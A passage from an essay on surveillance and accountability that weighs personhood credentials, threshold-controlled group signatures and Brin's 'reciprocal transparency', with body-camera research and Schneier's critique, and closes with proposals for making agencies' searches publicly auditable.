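OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but she had a second account. If OpenAI had required one personhood credential per user, it might have kept her out without knowing her name, but it also couldn't have told the police who she was. The EU's proof would neither have kept her out nor identified her, because it is designed so that websites can't use it to recognise a returning visitor.

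One possible compromise is the group signature, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst described in 1991. It lets a member of a group sign anonymously, while a chosen authority can reveal the signer if necessary. A society could divide that authority among, say, a court, a privacy regulator, a parliamentary committee, the issuer and a civil liberties group, and require any three to agree before revealing a signer. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of giving in to improper pressure, the chance that at least three would do so would be about 0.9 per cent.

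This safeguard works only if the bodies are independent. A government that controls the courts and parliament may need to pressure only one more body, and it can change the law that set up the arrangement. Such a credential also fails Adler and colleagues' requirement that nobody be able to trace users, even if issuers and websites work together. It would suit a service where tracing is important, such as made-to-order DNA, better than a health forum.

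### Letting citizens watch the watchers

David Brin, a scientist and science fiction writer, takes almost the opposite approach. *The Transparent Society* (1998) argues that cameras will spread regardless of the law, and that the important choice is who can see the pictures. Brin imagines two cities full of cameras, one where only the police see the pictures and another where any citizen can look through any public camera, including those inside police headquarters. The second city has reciprocal transparency, in which officials who watch the public must let the public watch them.

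Recordings by bystanders can expose abuses that official supervision misses. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident. A teenager's phone video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and the officer went to prison for murder.

However, watching officials doesn't always change what they do. In Washington, DC, researchers randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 police officers and found no clear effect on the use of force or on complaints. That was only a partial test of Brin's idea, because the police controlled the recordings, and the results might differ if everyone could see them.

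The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal information doesn't create equal power. A police officer who learns your name can search for your record and arrest you, whereas learning the officer's name lets you file a complaint. Openness helps only when courts, newspapers or voters can act on what people see, and a tyrant might first stop them from doing so.

Reciprocal transparency is also hard to combine with the other designs. Anyone who could look through every camera could keep an eye on a corrupt officer, but could also follow a former wife to her new home. With easy nukes, footage of an arrest might show millions of viewers how to assemble the device.

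A narrower version would make the watchers' conduct public without exposing the private lives of the people they watch. An agency could publish how many people it searched for, under which rule, and how many turned out to be dangerous. It could tell people afterwards that it had investigated them, unless a court agreed to a delay. Independent inspectors could test a secret list of warning signs on ordinary messages and publish the share of innocent people it flags. None of this would show an attacker how to build anything, and it would give the public some evidence for debating what should count as suspicious.
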